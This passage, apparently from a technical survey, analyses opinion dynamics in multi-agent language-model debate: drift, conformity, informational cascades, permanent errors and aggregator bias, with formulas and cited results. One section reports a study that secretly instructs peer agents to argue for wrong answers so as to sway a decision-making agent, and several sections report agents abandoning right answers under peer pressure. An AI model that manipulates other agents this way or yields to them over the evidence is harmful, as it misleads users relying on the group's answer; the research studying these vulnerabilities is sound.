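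Some of the change in agents' opinions happens without any influence from other agents. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, gave ten agents different views on subsidies for electric cars and surveyed them over 20 rounds, with and without discussion. Claude Opus 5's opinions converged either way. Their standard deviation, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.47 to 0.16 with discussion and to 0.14 without it. GPT-4.1's fell to 0.34 with discussion but rose to 0.60 without it. If we fitted an averaging rule only to the discussions, we would attribute to peers changes that happen without them.

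Discussion can still move Claude agents. When the same researchers gave agents firmer personas, every Claude agent stayed on its assigned side without peers, but only 60% did after a discussion. The best-fitting rule also varied by model. It was Friedkin-Johnsen for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but a shared attractor for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini's best-fitting rule changed on a second topic.

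Results also depend on how researchers measure influence. Dhayalkar found many negative weights, while Yang found no model that moved away from a hostile neighbour. Suppose that reconsidering alone lowers an agent's estimate by 0.10, and a peer whose estimate is 0.30 higher raises it by 0.045. The estimate falls by 0.055, and dividing by the 0.30 gap gives a realized weight of −0.18, even though the peer pulled the agent upward. Yang's gain compares responses to different neighbour opinions, so any change that happens regardless of the neighbour's opinion cancels out. Some of Dhayalkar's negative weights may therefore reflect reconsidering rather than agents moving away from their peers.

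A slope measured from single exchanges does not reliably predict whether a group will converge. DeepSeek had the highest gain in Yang's tests, but six DeepSeek agents stayed far apart when they debated in ordinary prose. Claude and GPT-5.5, which had the lowest gains, converged. How far an agent moves after reading a whole group's arguments predicted convergence much better across 16 models, with a correlation of −0.70 between that movement and the final spread. Topology also mattered. After four rounds, Claude's and GPT-5.5's opinions were about 35 points apart in a ring but at most 5 points apart when everyone read everyone. This fits Dhayalkar's result if topology affects how quickly agents agree more than what they agree on.

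Even a group that averages exactly can drift if agents misread one another. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) stored each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. The model put the belief into words, a second call to the same model turned the words back into a number, and a fixed formula updated the listeners' beliefs. On an invented policy question, 20 easily persuaded agents began with a mean of 0.50. The groups settled at 0.50 with GPT-5.4 and 0.44 with GPT-5.4 mini, but at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. Small errors in one direction accumulated over 20 rounds, and an observer who saw only the final opinions could easily mistake the result for a strong leaning.

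### Separating truth from leaning

Six of Dhayalkar's eight models drifted further upward on true claims than on false ones, by 0.07 to 0.28. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that, on logic problems, agents in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time, while those facing a wrong majority did worse, especially with weaker models. Both results could come from a pull towards the truth or from a leaning that is usually correct.

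To separate the effect of the model's leaning from that of the truth, an experiment needs questions on which the two disagree. Researchers could collect statements with checkable answers and measure the probability the model assigns to each when asked alone. They would then choose four equal sets: true statements rated at about 0.2, true ones at 0.8, false ones at 0.2 and false ones at 0.8. They should measure the ratings again after choosing, because some will have been unusually high or low by chance. Including each statement's negation would reveal a tendency to agree with everything.

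Every group would start at an average of 0.5, or at 0.3 or 0.7 to test the influence of the start. If only the leaning matters, true and false statements with the same solo rating will end in the same place. If the truth has its own pull, the true ones will end higher. The researchers could estimate both effects by fitting

final mean = A + B × starting mean + C × solo rating + D × truth,

where truth is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. B measures the influence of the start, C that of the leaning and D that of the truth. Because the four sets are equal in size, C and D don't get mixed up.

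The solo rating should come from agents that have reconsidered alone for as many rounds as the groups discuss. Otherwise D would also include corrections that a model makes just by thinking longer. Some groups should exchange only numbers and others full arguments. If D is positive only with arguments, the agents are probably responding to the content of the arguments. With five agents and as much random variation as in the counting model, 20 repeated discussions of one statement would give a standard error of about four percentage points, so the experiment would need many statements.

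The researchers could also change the leaning while the truth stays fixed. Brockers and colleagues came close to this by training copies of the Mixtral model on Telegram messages with different views on climate change. The agents' resting points moved towards the views in their training messages, including those that contradict the scientific consensus. This is the most direct evidence for the leaning, but it covers one topic and one older model, and the training may also have changed which arguments the agents found convincing. Repeating the experiment with mathematical statements would help, because the agents could then check the arguments against a false leaning.

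## When an early error becomes permanent

If a model leans towards a wrong answer, groups of its agents tend to reach that answer however the discussion starts. Other errors arise by chance, when a few agents make a mistake early and the rest follow them. A second run of the same group might have avoided the error. Such an error is effectively permanent when further rounds almost never reverse it. This can happen because agents accumulate counts of past answers until new ones hardly matter, because they conform to a majority, or because they answer in sequence and each trusts the answers before its own.

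### Counts that pile up

In Choi and colleagues' counting model, every answer an agent reads adds one to its counts, so each new round is a smaller share of the total. Suppose five agents each have three counts out of five for the right answer, but only one of them happens to give it. Everyone's chance of being right falls from 60% to 40%, and because the process is a martingale, later rounds won't raise it on average. If all five agents then answered correctly, the chance would return to 60%. If it were still 40% after nine rounds, five correct answers would raise it only to 45%.

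We can calculate how much each round decides. Write p(t) for an agent's chance of being right after round t, and S(t) for its total count (S no longer stands for the aggregator). Agents that all read one another and start alike have the same counts, so S(t) = S(0) + 5t. The number of right answers among the five has a variance of 5p(1 − p), where p is the chance before the round. Dividing by S(t) turns counts into chances, so the variance of p(t) is

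5 p(t − 1) (1 − p(t − 1)) / S(t)².

Since the average of p doesn't change, the average of p(1 − p) must fall by exactly this amount. That quantity is a measure of uncertainty, largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, and each round removes a fraction 5/S(t)² of it. Over a whole debate, the variance of the final belief is

p(0) (1 − p(0)) × [1 − (1 − 5/S(1)²)(1 − 5/S(2)²)(1 − 5/S(3)²)…].

With a starting count of 5, the first exchange removes 5/10², or 5%, and all rounds together remove 12.25%, so the first exchange accounts for 41% of the eventual variance. With a starting count of 1, the first exchange removes 13.9% of a total 23.3%, so its share rises to 60%.

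| Share of the eventual variance fixed (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting count 1 | 60 | 75 | 82 | 88 | 94 |
| Starting count 5 | 41 | 58 | 68 | 78 | 87 |
| Starting count 50 | 9 | 16 | 22 | 32 | 49 |

Agents with a starting count of 50 have a firm leaning, so no single round has much effect and the final belief varies little. With a starting count of 5, a group at 40% after the first exchange has about a 25% chance of ending above 50%, but that chance is about 7% for a group still at 40% after nine rounds.

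These figures illustrate how the model behaves and are not measurements of real agents. Nobody knows what starting count would describe a given language model, and an agent has no count from earlier rounds unless those rounds stay in its prompt.

### Following the majority

Agents can conform even without a tally of votes. Above the threshold in Okawa's model, a group has two stable outcomes, and once it crosses the tipping point to the wrong one, every further round keeps it there.

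Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, reached a similar conclusion from the Bayesian model that Hu and colleagues later used. In this model, agents treat each response as evidence about which interpretation of the question is right. Even if the question itself favours the right interpretation by 20 to 1, three wrong responses that each count 3 to 1 against it cut its probability to 43%, and five cut it to 8%. Estornell and Liu prove that if enough responses share an interpretation, that interpretation alone determines the next answer, regardless of the question. They also prove that in a very large group of identical agents, a further round almost never changes which interpretation the agents find most likely. Like Hu and colleagues' proof, both proofs assume that the responses are independent evidence, which copies of one model may not provide.

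To check this, they showed GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral eleven prepared responses and varied how many gave a particular answer. The models were more likely to repeat the answer when more of the responses gave it. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested conformed, but that ten other participants often had no more effect than five, which fits De Marzo and colleagues' results on group size. The models hardly moved towards answers far from their own, so they are more likely to adopt a plausible mistake than an absurd one.

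### Answering in sequence

The third route is the informational cascade, an idea from economics. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes situations in which it makes sense for people to ignore their own information and copy those who chose before them.

Suppose agents answer one at a time. Each has a private hint that is right 60% of the time, and sees the earlier answers but not the hints behind them. The first two agents follow their own hints, assuming the second does so even when its hint contradicts the first answer. If the first two agree, the third should copy them even when its own hint disagrees, because two hints outweigh one. But then its answer reveals nothing about its hint, so the fourth agent is in the same position and copies too, as does every agent after it.

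If the first two hints are both wrong, which happens 16% of the time, a wrong cascade begins. If the first two agents disagree, their answers cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The chance that a wrong cascade eventually forms is 0.4² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 31%.

Adding agents doesn't reduce this risk. The last agent in a very long line is right 69% of the time, while a vote among only 25 private answers is right 85% of the time. The gap is much smaller in a group of five, where the last agent is right 67% of the time and a vote is right 68% of the time.

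In a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues note that a cascade can block learning completely. It is also fragile. It rests on about two hints no matter how many agents have joined, so a little new public evidence can break it. In the counting model, by contrast, each copied answer would add weight. If language models count copies as evidence, their cascades will be harder to break than the economists' theory suggests.

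Most debates don't fit this theory well, because the agents revise at the same time and share their reasoning, which can pass on the hints. The theory fits better when agents work one after another and see only earlier agents' conclusions. Later analyses of some experiments with people found that mistaken cascades tended to correct themselves. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) examines whether this is also true of language models and reports that they are vulnerable to runaway cascades instead.

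### How often agents give up right answers

The usual human benchmark for conformity is Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment. People went along with the group in about 32% of the trials in which it unanimously gave a wrong answer, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). Conformity varies widely among language models. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that gave in to their peers was 8% for Qwen3.5-4B, 25% for a Gemma model, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for a Llama model.

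Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that ordinary debate lowered accuracy more often than it raised it. They ran three-agent groups for two rounds, using ten combinations of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The vote after debate was less accurate than the vote on first answers in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. Many of the differences are no larger than the standard errors, but the accuracy of the group with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU.

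In that study, more agents switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and a right agent was most likely to switch when neither of the others agreed with it. Agents that had kept their right answers in the first round gave them up more easily in the second. This fits conformity better than accumulated counts, which should make agents less likely to switch as the rounds go on.

An agent that disagrees with all its peers may be less sure of its answer and might have changed it without seeing theirs. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* tests this by giving the same agents three chances to revise the same first answer: alone, after reading four peers' answers, and after reading the peers' reasoning as well. On MMLU-Pro questions that had divided the group, GPT-4o agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Of the agents that didn't change their answer alone, 29% adopted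 a peer's answer after seeing only the answers. Of these changes, 295 were from right to wrong, 349 from wrong to right, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

The table covers only agents that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone. Every wrong agent in the table had at least one peer with the right answer.

| Peers who shared the agent's answer (of four) | Right to wrong, answers only (%) | Wrong to right, answers only (%) | Right to wrong, with reasoning (%) | Wrong to right, with reasoning (%) |
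|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4 | 60.1 | 95.9 | 75.8 |
| 1 | 41.6 | 47.9 | 61.3 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 34.0 | 24.9 | 43.5 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 18.9 | 6.5 | 14.8 |

When right and wrong agents have the same amount of support, the wrong ones switch answers more often, by 8 to 9 percentage points on average. Most wrong agents get little chance to benefit from this modest tendency towards the truth, because 49% of them had no peer with the right answer and only 11% faced a majority with the right answer.

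The most worrying result is in the top row, where 94 of the 98 agents that were right while all four peers disagreed adopted a wrong answer after reading the peers' reasoning. The right answer seldom comes back once no agent holds it. In a separate test, the researchers chose which answers a wrong agent saw. The agent switched to the right answer in 5.6% of cases when no peer had it, 14.0% when one did, 61.2% when two did and 89.2% when three did. So a group that loses its last right answer is close to locked into its error, though a single-round test can't show how long the error lasts.

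GPT-4o may be unusually easy to persuade. On 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed susceptible, it accepted a wrong answer 87% of the time when the answer came with a plausible argument, compared with 54% for Qwen3-Plus and 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a small group, one agent changing its answer this way can decide the outcome. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), a single agent following the majority could wipe out the group's gain from discussion if the majority was worse, or create that gain if it was better.

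### Remedies and what they cost

Most loops already collect private answers first, which prevents a cascade in the opening round. A stronger remedy is to vote on those answers and skip the discussion. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, voting would have been at least as accurate as debate in most comparisons, and it saves every model call after the first round. But it also loses any corrections the agents might have made during discussion. A group with one agent from each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU by debating.

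Rechecking alone costs a little more. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* compares it with debate on 4,900 questions, with agents revising only where they disagreed:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 75.1 | 700 |
| Vote on first answers | 76.2 | 3,500 |
| Vote after rechecking alone | 77.4 | 4,469 |
| Vote after reading peers' answers | 77.2 | 4,522 |
| Vote after reading peers' reasoning | 77.4 | 7,019 |

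Rechecking achieved the whole gain of a full debate with 36% fewer tokens. This supports rechecking instead of reading peers' answers, but not necessarily rechecking before reading them, since no agent in the study did one and then the other. Rechecking also doesn't make agents immune to peer influence, because the 29% who conformed had all kept their answers when they reconsidered alone. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, an earlier paper, reports that a single agent can also get stuck, because further reflection produces no new ideas once the model is confident in a wrong solution.

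Another remedy is to let agents read fewer of their peers. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, trained a small network to decide after each round who reads whom, based on how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. A second network sets how randomly each agent samples its words. In ordinary debates among three Qwen3-8B agents, 23% to 51% of correct minority answers changed to the wrong majority answer in the next round, depending on the benchmark, compared with 13% to 18% when the trained networks were used. The networks also raised the share of wrong minority answers that changed to the correct majority answer, from 65% to 79% without them to 83% to 95% with them. Some of these rates must rest on few cases, because wrong majorities are rare on the easier benchmarks.

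This system averaged 72.3% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 65.3% for ordinary debate and 66.6% for a vote over 16 answers. It used 10,900 tokens per problem, while the debate used 33,500 and the vote used 23,700. It needs training questions with known answers and about four hours on one graphics card. Part of the gain may come from the sampling settings, though removing the choice of peers hurt performance the most in Wu and colleagues' tests.

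Cutting links at random or by a fixed plan is less promising. A missing link blocks corrections as well as errors. Wu and colleagues' system, with six agents built on three small models, averaged 70.0% on three benchmarks. A fixed star reached 58.0% and a fixed ring 52.7%, and both used over 50% more tokens. Estornell and Liu instead kept the responses that differed most from one another, which made agents less likely to echo the majority. Together with two other changes, this raised the accuracy of six GPT-3.5 agents on MMLU from 74% to 79%. One of those two changes has a model find and rewrite errors in every response, which takes several extra calls per agent. Some of the changes did harm when used alone.

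Telling agents to resist their peers is easy but has achieved little. When Wynn and colleagues promised agents a payoff for correct answers, the agents in many cases abandoned right answers more often. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, researchers gave a prompt encouraging independence to the fifth of agents most likely to switch answers. It reduced harmful switches by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The same prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points when the researchers gave it only to high-risk agents they knew were right, so the difficulty is in identifying which agents to protect.

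A fresh restart discards the discussion and begins again with new private answers. If 30% of runs settle on an error by chance, a majority vote over three separate runs will be wrong about 22% of the time and use three times the compute. But if the model's own bias makes 90% of runs go wrong, the same vote will be wrong 97% of the time. The closest evidence is Wu and colleagues' vote over 16 independent answers, which amounts to restarting without any discussion. It was slightly more accurate than ordinary debate on both mathematics and general questions and used fewer tokens.

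### Locked in or just slow

A wrong answer that survives three rounds may still be corrected later. If a wrong group has a 5% chance of correcting itself in each round, 86% of such groups will still be wrong after three rounds, but only 5% after sixty. Wynn and colleagues ran two rounds and *Not All Flips Are Conformity* ran only one, too few to distinguish a permanent error from one that is corrected slowly.

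To test whether an early error is permanent or just slow to correct, an experimenter could take groups that agree on a wrong answer, let them continue for many rounds, and record how many recover in each round. A steady recovery rate means the loop is slow, while a rate that falls towards zero means the error is becoming permanent. If no group recovers in a total of 300 rounds across all groups, the chance of recovery is probably below 1% per round.

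Fresh groups should answer the same questions for comparison. If they usually answer correctly while the old groups stay wrong, the early rounds caused the error. If the fresh groups make the same mistake, the model is biased toward that answer, and changing the early rounds is unlikely to help much.

The experimenter could also test which route led to the error by adding one checked fact to the record at different rounds. The fact should break a cascade no matter when it arrives. If the error came from accumulated counts, the fact should have less effect the later it arrives. A conformist group should drift back to its error unless the fact persuades enough agents to move the group past the tipping point.

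An agent that has given in to its peers may still hold its original view. *Silent Dissent* looked for traces of that view in the models' internal activity. In Qwen3.6-27B agents that had given in, the trace was 45% as strong as in agents whose peers agreed with them, while in Llama it was 6% as strong. These ratios are rough because they compare different questions. A simpler check is to ask each agent the question again without showing it the discussion. If it answers correctly, the error depends on what the agent reads in the loop, and removing the old answers from the prompt may be enough to undo it.

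## How far the aggregator's summary steers the final answer

In a loop with an aggregator, one agent decides what all the others read. In the flight example, an accurate summary that omitted the time difference led two agents to a wrong answer. An aggregator may also slant its summaries towards its own answer. A slight slant would hardly matter in a single summary, but it could build up over the rounds because the aggregator writes a new summary in each one.

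### A slight lean, repeated every round

Treat opinions as numbers on a scale, as the averaging view does. (The letters a, b, s and v have new meanings here.) Let m(t) be the agents' mean opinion after round t, and v the aggregator's own view, which never changes. The aggregator mixes a share b of its view into the agents' mean, so the summary expresses the opinion

S(t) = (1 − b) m(t) + b v.

Each agent then gives weight a to the summary and weight 1 − a to its own current opinion. Averaged over the agents, this gives

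m(t + 1) = (1 − a) m(t) + a S(t) = m(t) + ab (v − m(t)).

The group's mean therefore moves a fraction ab of the way to the aggregator's view each round. After T rounds, that view makes up 1 − (1 − ab)ᵀ of the mean. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, its share is 14% after three rounds and 40% after ten. The share keeps growing towards 100%, though more slowly if b is smaller.

Suppose the agents start by giving the answer 12:00 a probability of 0.6 on average, while the aggregator gives it 0.2. The mean falls to 0.54 after three rounds and below 0.5 in the sixth. The agents' differences halve every round, so after three rounds only an eighth of their initial disagreement is left, and the group looks settled while its mean is still moving. Stopping the loop once the agents agree therefore limits the aggregator's influence, which would keep building if the loop ran for a large, fixed number of rounds.

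Letting the aggregator write the final answer adds its view once more. Its share of the answer is then 1 − (1 − b)(1 − ab)ᵀ, which is 23% after three rounds instead of 14%.

Agents that keep some attachment to their first answers, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, put a ceiling on the aggregator's share. If each agent gives weight s to its first answer and applies the rule above with the rest, then

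m(t + 1) = s m(0) + (1 − s) [(1 − ab) m(t) + ab v].

Setting m(t + 1) equal to m(t) shows that the aggregator's share stops growing at

(1 − s)ab / (s + (1 − s)ab).

With s = 0.2, the limit is 17%. Showing agents their first answers again in every round may therefore be an easy way to protect against a slanted aggregator.

An aggregator that updates its own view is an ordinary member of a DeGroot group. Suppose that in each round the agents give weight a to its current opinion, while it keeps weight b on that opinion and gives the rest to the agents' mean. Its influence weight w must then satisfy w = a(1 − w) + bw, so

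w = a / (a + 1 − b).

With the same numbers, the aggregator's influence weight is 36%. Golub and Jackson's leader, who had an influence weight of 0.5, corresponds to a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. The 36% is high because the agents' first revision draws on an opinion that the aggregator formed before reading theirs. In most loops, the aggregator reads the agents' opinions before it writes, so they take in only a share ab of its original view. Its influence weight then drops from 36% to ab / (ab + 1 − b), or 5%.

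| Aggregator's share of the group's mean (%), a = 0.5, b = 0.1 | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed view | 5 | 14 | 40 | 100 |
| Fixed view, agents keep weight 0.2 on their first answers | 4 | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| Updates its view, reads before it writes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Updates its view, agents read it before it has read them | 50 | 38 | 36 | 36 |

A language model that starts each summary from a fresh prompt is probably better described as having a fixed leaning, because the same leaning then affects every summary. An aggregator may be closer to having a leaning that updates if its prompt includes its earlier summaries or if an agent's argument changes its position.

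Random errors shift the group's mean much less than a constant bias of the same size. In the example, the aggregator's bias initially lowers the summary by 0.04, and after ten rounds it has moved the group's mean by 0.16. Random errors of about 0.04 would partly cancel, typically leaving the mean off by about 0.06 after the same number of rounds.

The rule for a fixed view has the same form as the earlier rule for agents that share a leaning, with ab in place of the small pull e. So we can't tell from the final opinions whether the agents or the aggregator had the leaning. When both run on the same model, they will usually lean the same way, and the aggregator only speeds up the drift.

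### Centralized debate and the missing vote

Choi and colleagues also tested centralized debate, in which a central agent writes the updated response each round. Centralized debate did much worse than the vote on first answers.

| Accuracy (%) | Vote | Decentralized, 2 rounds | Centralized, 2 rounds | Centralized, 3 rounds | Centralized, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of seven benchmarks | 76.9 | 73.8 | 65.5 | 66.1 | 66.7 |
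| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 99.0 | 76.0 | 43.0 | 48.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, word problems | 94.0 | 88.7 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average of seven benchmarks | 72.4 | 69.3 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 82.0 | 78.7 | 69.5 | 65.1 | 58.5 |

An aggregator biased towards its own answers probably didn't cause Qwen's collapse in arithmetic. Qwen gets 81% of these problems right when it answers alone, so that bias should usually have helped the group. The damage should also have grown with more rounds, but accuracy rose from 43% to 55%. Llama's results fit the theory better, since they got worse between rounds 2 and 5. But an unbiased aggregator that lost a few right answers in every round would also make the results worse over time.

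The lack of a final vote in centralized debate explains much of Qwen's result. After two rounds, the central agent was about as accurate as an individual agent in decentralized debate, where individual agents averaged 48.8% on arithmetic and 72.7% on word problems. Decentralized debate scored higher because its five agents voted at the end.

The synthesis may also have been weak. The published prompts contain a single debate template, with an instruction to use the other opinions as advice but no separate instruction for combining them. Every response had a limit of 512 tokens, so an agent that reworked several solutions could run out of space before giving its answer. A single Qwen2.5-32B agent scored only 75.7% on word problems, below the 87.1% of the 7-billion-parameter version, which suggests that the scoring program missed some unfinished or badly formatted answers.

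The gap between centralized debate and the vote depends heavily on the task, and also on the model. With Qwen2.5-32B, centralized debate scored 80.0% to 83.3% on word problems, against 94.3% for the vote, but the two methods tied at 86.7% on sentence completion. When the 7B agents had different personas, centralized debate trailed the vote by more than 30 points on word problems and by about two to three on medical questions. Across the five benchmarks outside mathematics, two rounds of centralized debate with the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B agents averaged 68.5%, almost level with the vote's 69.1%. With Llama, the gap on the same benchmarks was eight points.

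### When the majority is wrong

An aggregator that always follows the majority can only match the accuracy of a majority vote. Steering the final answer away from the majority improves accuracy only if the aggregator corrects wrong majority answers more often than it overturns right ones.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, measured both kinds of overruling. Their system, AgentAuditor, splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges similar steps into a tree that forks wherever the agents diverge. At each fork, a model reads the steps that the branches share and the next few steps of each branch, then picks a branch. It also receives the number of agents that support each branch, but its instructions are to judge by the quality of the reasoning and ignore popularity.

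They compared this with a judge that reads the full solutions and chooses one, and with a solver that works the problem out again. The questions came from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and from AMC, an American mathematics competition.

| Share of cases answered correctly (%) | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, only a minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, only a minority right |
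|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Judge | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| Solver | 76.9 | 34.7 | 75.0 | 3.6 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

On GSM8K, the judge gave a wrong answer in 10.4% of the cases where the majority was right, and the right answer in only 6.7% of the cases where a minority was right, so it could hardly distinguish the two. It would be more accurate than majority voting only if the majority were right in less than 39% of these cases. For AgentAuditor, that threshold is 96%.

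The AMC results probably come from only a few cases. The paper gives no counts, but 72.7% is 8 out of 11 and 81.8% is 9 out of 11. If there were only eleven cases, AgentAuditor got just one more right than the judge. Part of its lead on GSM8K may come from training, because Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor to choose correct branches regardless of how many agents supported them.

Tests on factual questions separate the effect of using an auditor from the effect of training it. Three agents answered questions from MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, and from TriviaQA. An auditor with no extra training beat the agents' vote by 2.5 points on MuSiQue and 1.1 on TriviaQA, while the trained auditor beat it by 4.4 and 3.5.

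These tests also show that a judge can correct many of the vote's errors and still lower overall accuracy. On about 3,000 TriviaQA questions, the judge corrected 53% of the vote's errors in cases where some agent had the right answer, compared with 48% for the trained auditor. But the judge's overall accuracy was 1.3 points lower than the vote's. The published percentages imply that the judge corrected about 150 wrong answers and changed about 190 right answers to wrong ones, while the trained auditor corrected about 140 and changed about 30 to wrong ones. Neither could fix most of the vote's errors, because in 76% of them no agent had given the right answer.

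Without special training, stronger models recover the right answer in a fair share of cases where only a minority of agents gave it. In *PoTRE*, Kankariya and Arık (2026) ran four agents on the same model but gave each a different procedure. One debated with a critic, one planned and delegated, one generated several candidates and selected among them, and one reasoned step by step. An aggregator then read the four answers with their reasoning. They tested the system on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions, and looked at cases where a wrong answer had more support than the right one.

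| Model | Cases with an outvoted right answer | Rescued by the aggregator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 140 | 41.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 170 | 32.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 206 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 209 | 22.0 |

Kankariya and Arık put the net gain at 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points, but that figure is the number of rescues divided by the number of questions, without subtracting the right majorities that the aggregator overruled. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the aggregator still scored 49.9%, above the best single agent (48.4%) and a vote over 16 ordinary answers (46.0%). At least one of the four agents was right on 56.0% of the questions.

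The aggregator was least useful when no two agents agreed. On the 208 questions where all four Gemini 3 Flash agents gave different answers, one of them was right 20.7% of the time, but the aggregator was right only 5.8% of the time. Picking one of the four answers at random would have been right about 5.2% of the time. When the agents gave two different answers, one of the two was right 52.6% of the time, and the aggregator was right 35.9% of the time.

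The aggregator's instructions also had some effect. Of the same 170 outvoted answers from Gemini 3 Flash, the aggregator rescued 33.5% when told to reason step by step, 28.8% when told to trust its instinct, and 25.3% when given a neutral instruction. The largest difference is 14 cases, so chance may account for part of it.

Training can make even a small aggregator model more accurate than majority voting. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-1.7B write eight solutions to each competition problem. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second copy of the model, called AggLM, to read the eight solutions and write a final one, rewarding it when the final answer was correct.

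| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Vote over eight | 67.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Untrained aggregator | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| AggLM | 70.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 |

On AIME 2025, AggLM raised accuracy from 35.7% to 50.0%, but a vote over the same eight solutions gained about ten of those fourteen points without it. Training raised the aggregator's score by five points. AggLM's advantage over the vote was largest when the most common answer had few votes, and it disappeared when most of the solutions agreed. AggLM also beat the vote when it combined solutions from the larger Qwen3-8B, but only by a point on AIME 2025.

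Zhao and colleagues got their best results by training on one problem where the majority answer was right for every two where it was wrong. They got 46.1% on AIME 2025 when they trained only on problems where the majority was wrong, and 46.7% when they kept all the problems where it was right. The model rarely earns a reward if the majority is always wrong, but if the majority is usually right, it can earn most of its rewards by choosing the majority answer.

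Each of these aggregators ran only once, at the end. In a loop, an aggregator could spread the correct answer to every agent by rescuing a correct minority, or spread an error by overruling a correct majority. The rescue rates alone are therefore not enough to predict a loop's accuracy after several summaries.

### When the agents steer the aggregator

The other agents can also sway the aggregator. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied a representative agent that reads five peers' opinions and makes the final decision. They secretly told zero to five of the peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. The tasks covered academic knowledge, social bias and the choice of software tools, and the models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

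With five honest peers, the representative was usually as accurate as it was alone, or slightly better. Most models also stayed accurate with one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy collapsed when there were three. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10% when all five peers misled it. Unlike most models, Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy steadily from the first misleading peer.

In the model's terms, most of these representatives had a small b once a majority opposed them. This makes a slanted aggregator less worrying, but it also means the aggregator no longer works as a check. If the honest peers answered correctly, a plain vote would give the right answer with two misleading peers and the wrong one with three, much as the representatives did. The collapse is also too abrupt to fit the linear rule above, and looks more like the S-shaped response to a majority under the shared-bias view.

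The representative's accuracy also depended on which models its peers were and how they argued. When Ko and colleagues replaced the misleading peers with more capable models, accuracy fell further. Three misleading Qwen2.5-14B peers sometimes swayed a Qwen representative more than three GPT-4o peers did, perhaps because models are more easily swayed by the style of their own family. Longer arguments reduced accuracy more, and appeals to credibility or logic could reduce it further. An aggregator with no leaning of its own may therefore still pass on the influence of the agents that write most, by giving them the most space in its summary.

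Some designs limit what the aggregator can decide. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts make separate estimates, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) gives all of these roles to language models. The facilitator's summary contains statistics on the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement and disagreement. After the last round, a formula computes the final estimate, usually as the panel's mean or median.

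This design gives the mediator less influence over the final answer. The mediator never writes that answer, so its view doesn't enter one more time at the end. A program could also supply the statistics, which would make b zero for the numbers, so that only the choice and wording of the arguments could be slanted. The panels that Lorenz and Fritz compared with human experts had only two rounds of estimates, so they read a single summary. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, a biased mediator's share would be 5%.

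Their accuracy results are weak evidence about the mediator's influence, though, because each panel made only one round of estimates and no agent read a summary. In those tests, panels of five GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 agents predicted how often AI systems would succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the real rates. The comparisons with human panels did include a summary, and the agents' estimates agreed with the humans' on most quantities, but we can't tell how much of that agreement came from the summary and how much from the agents' initial views.

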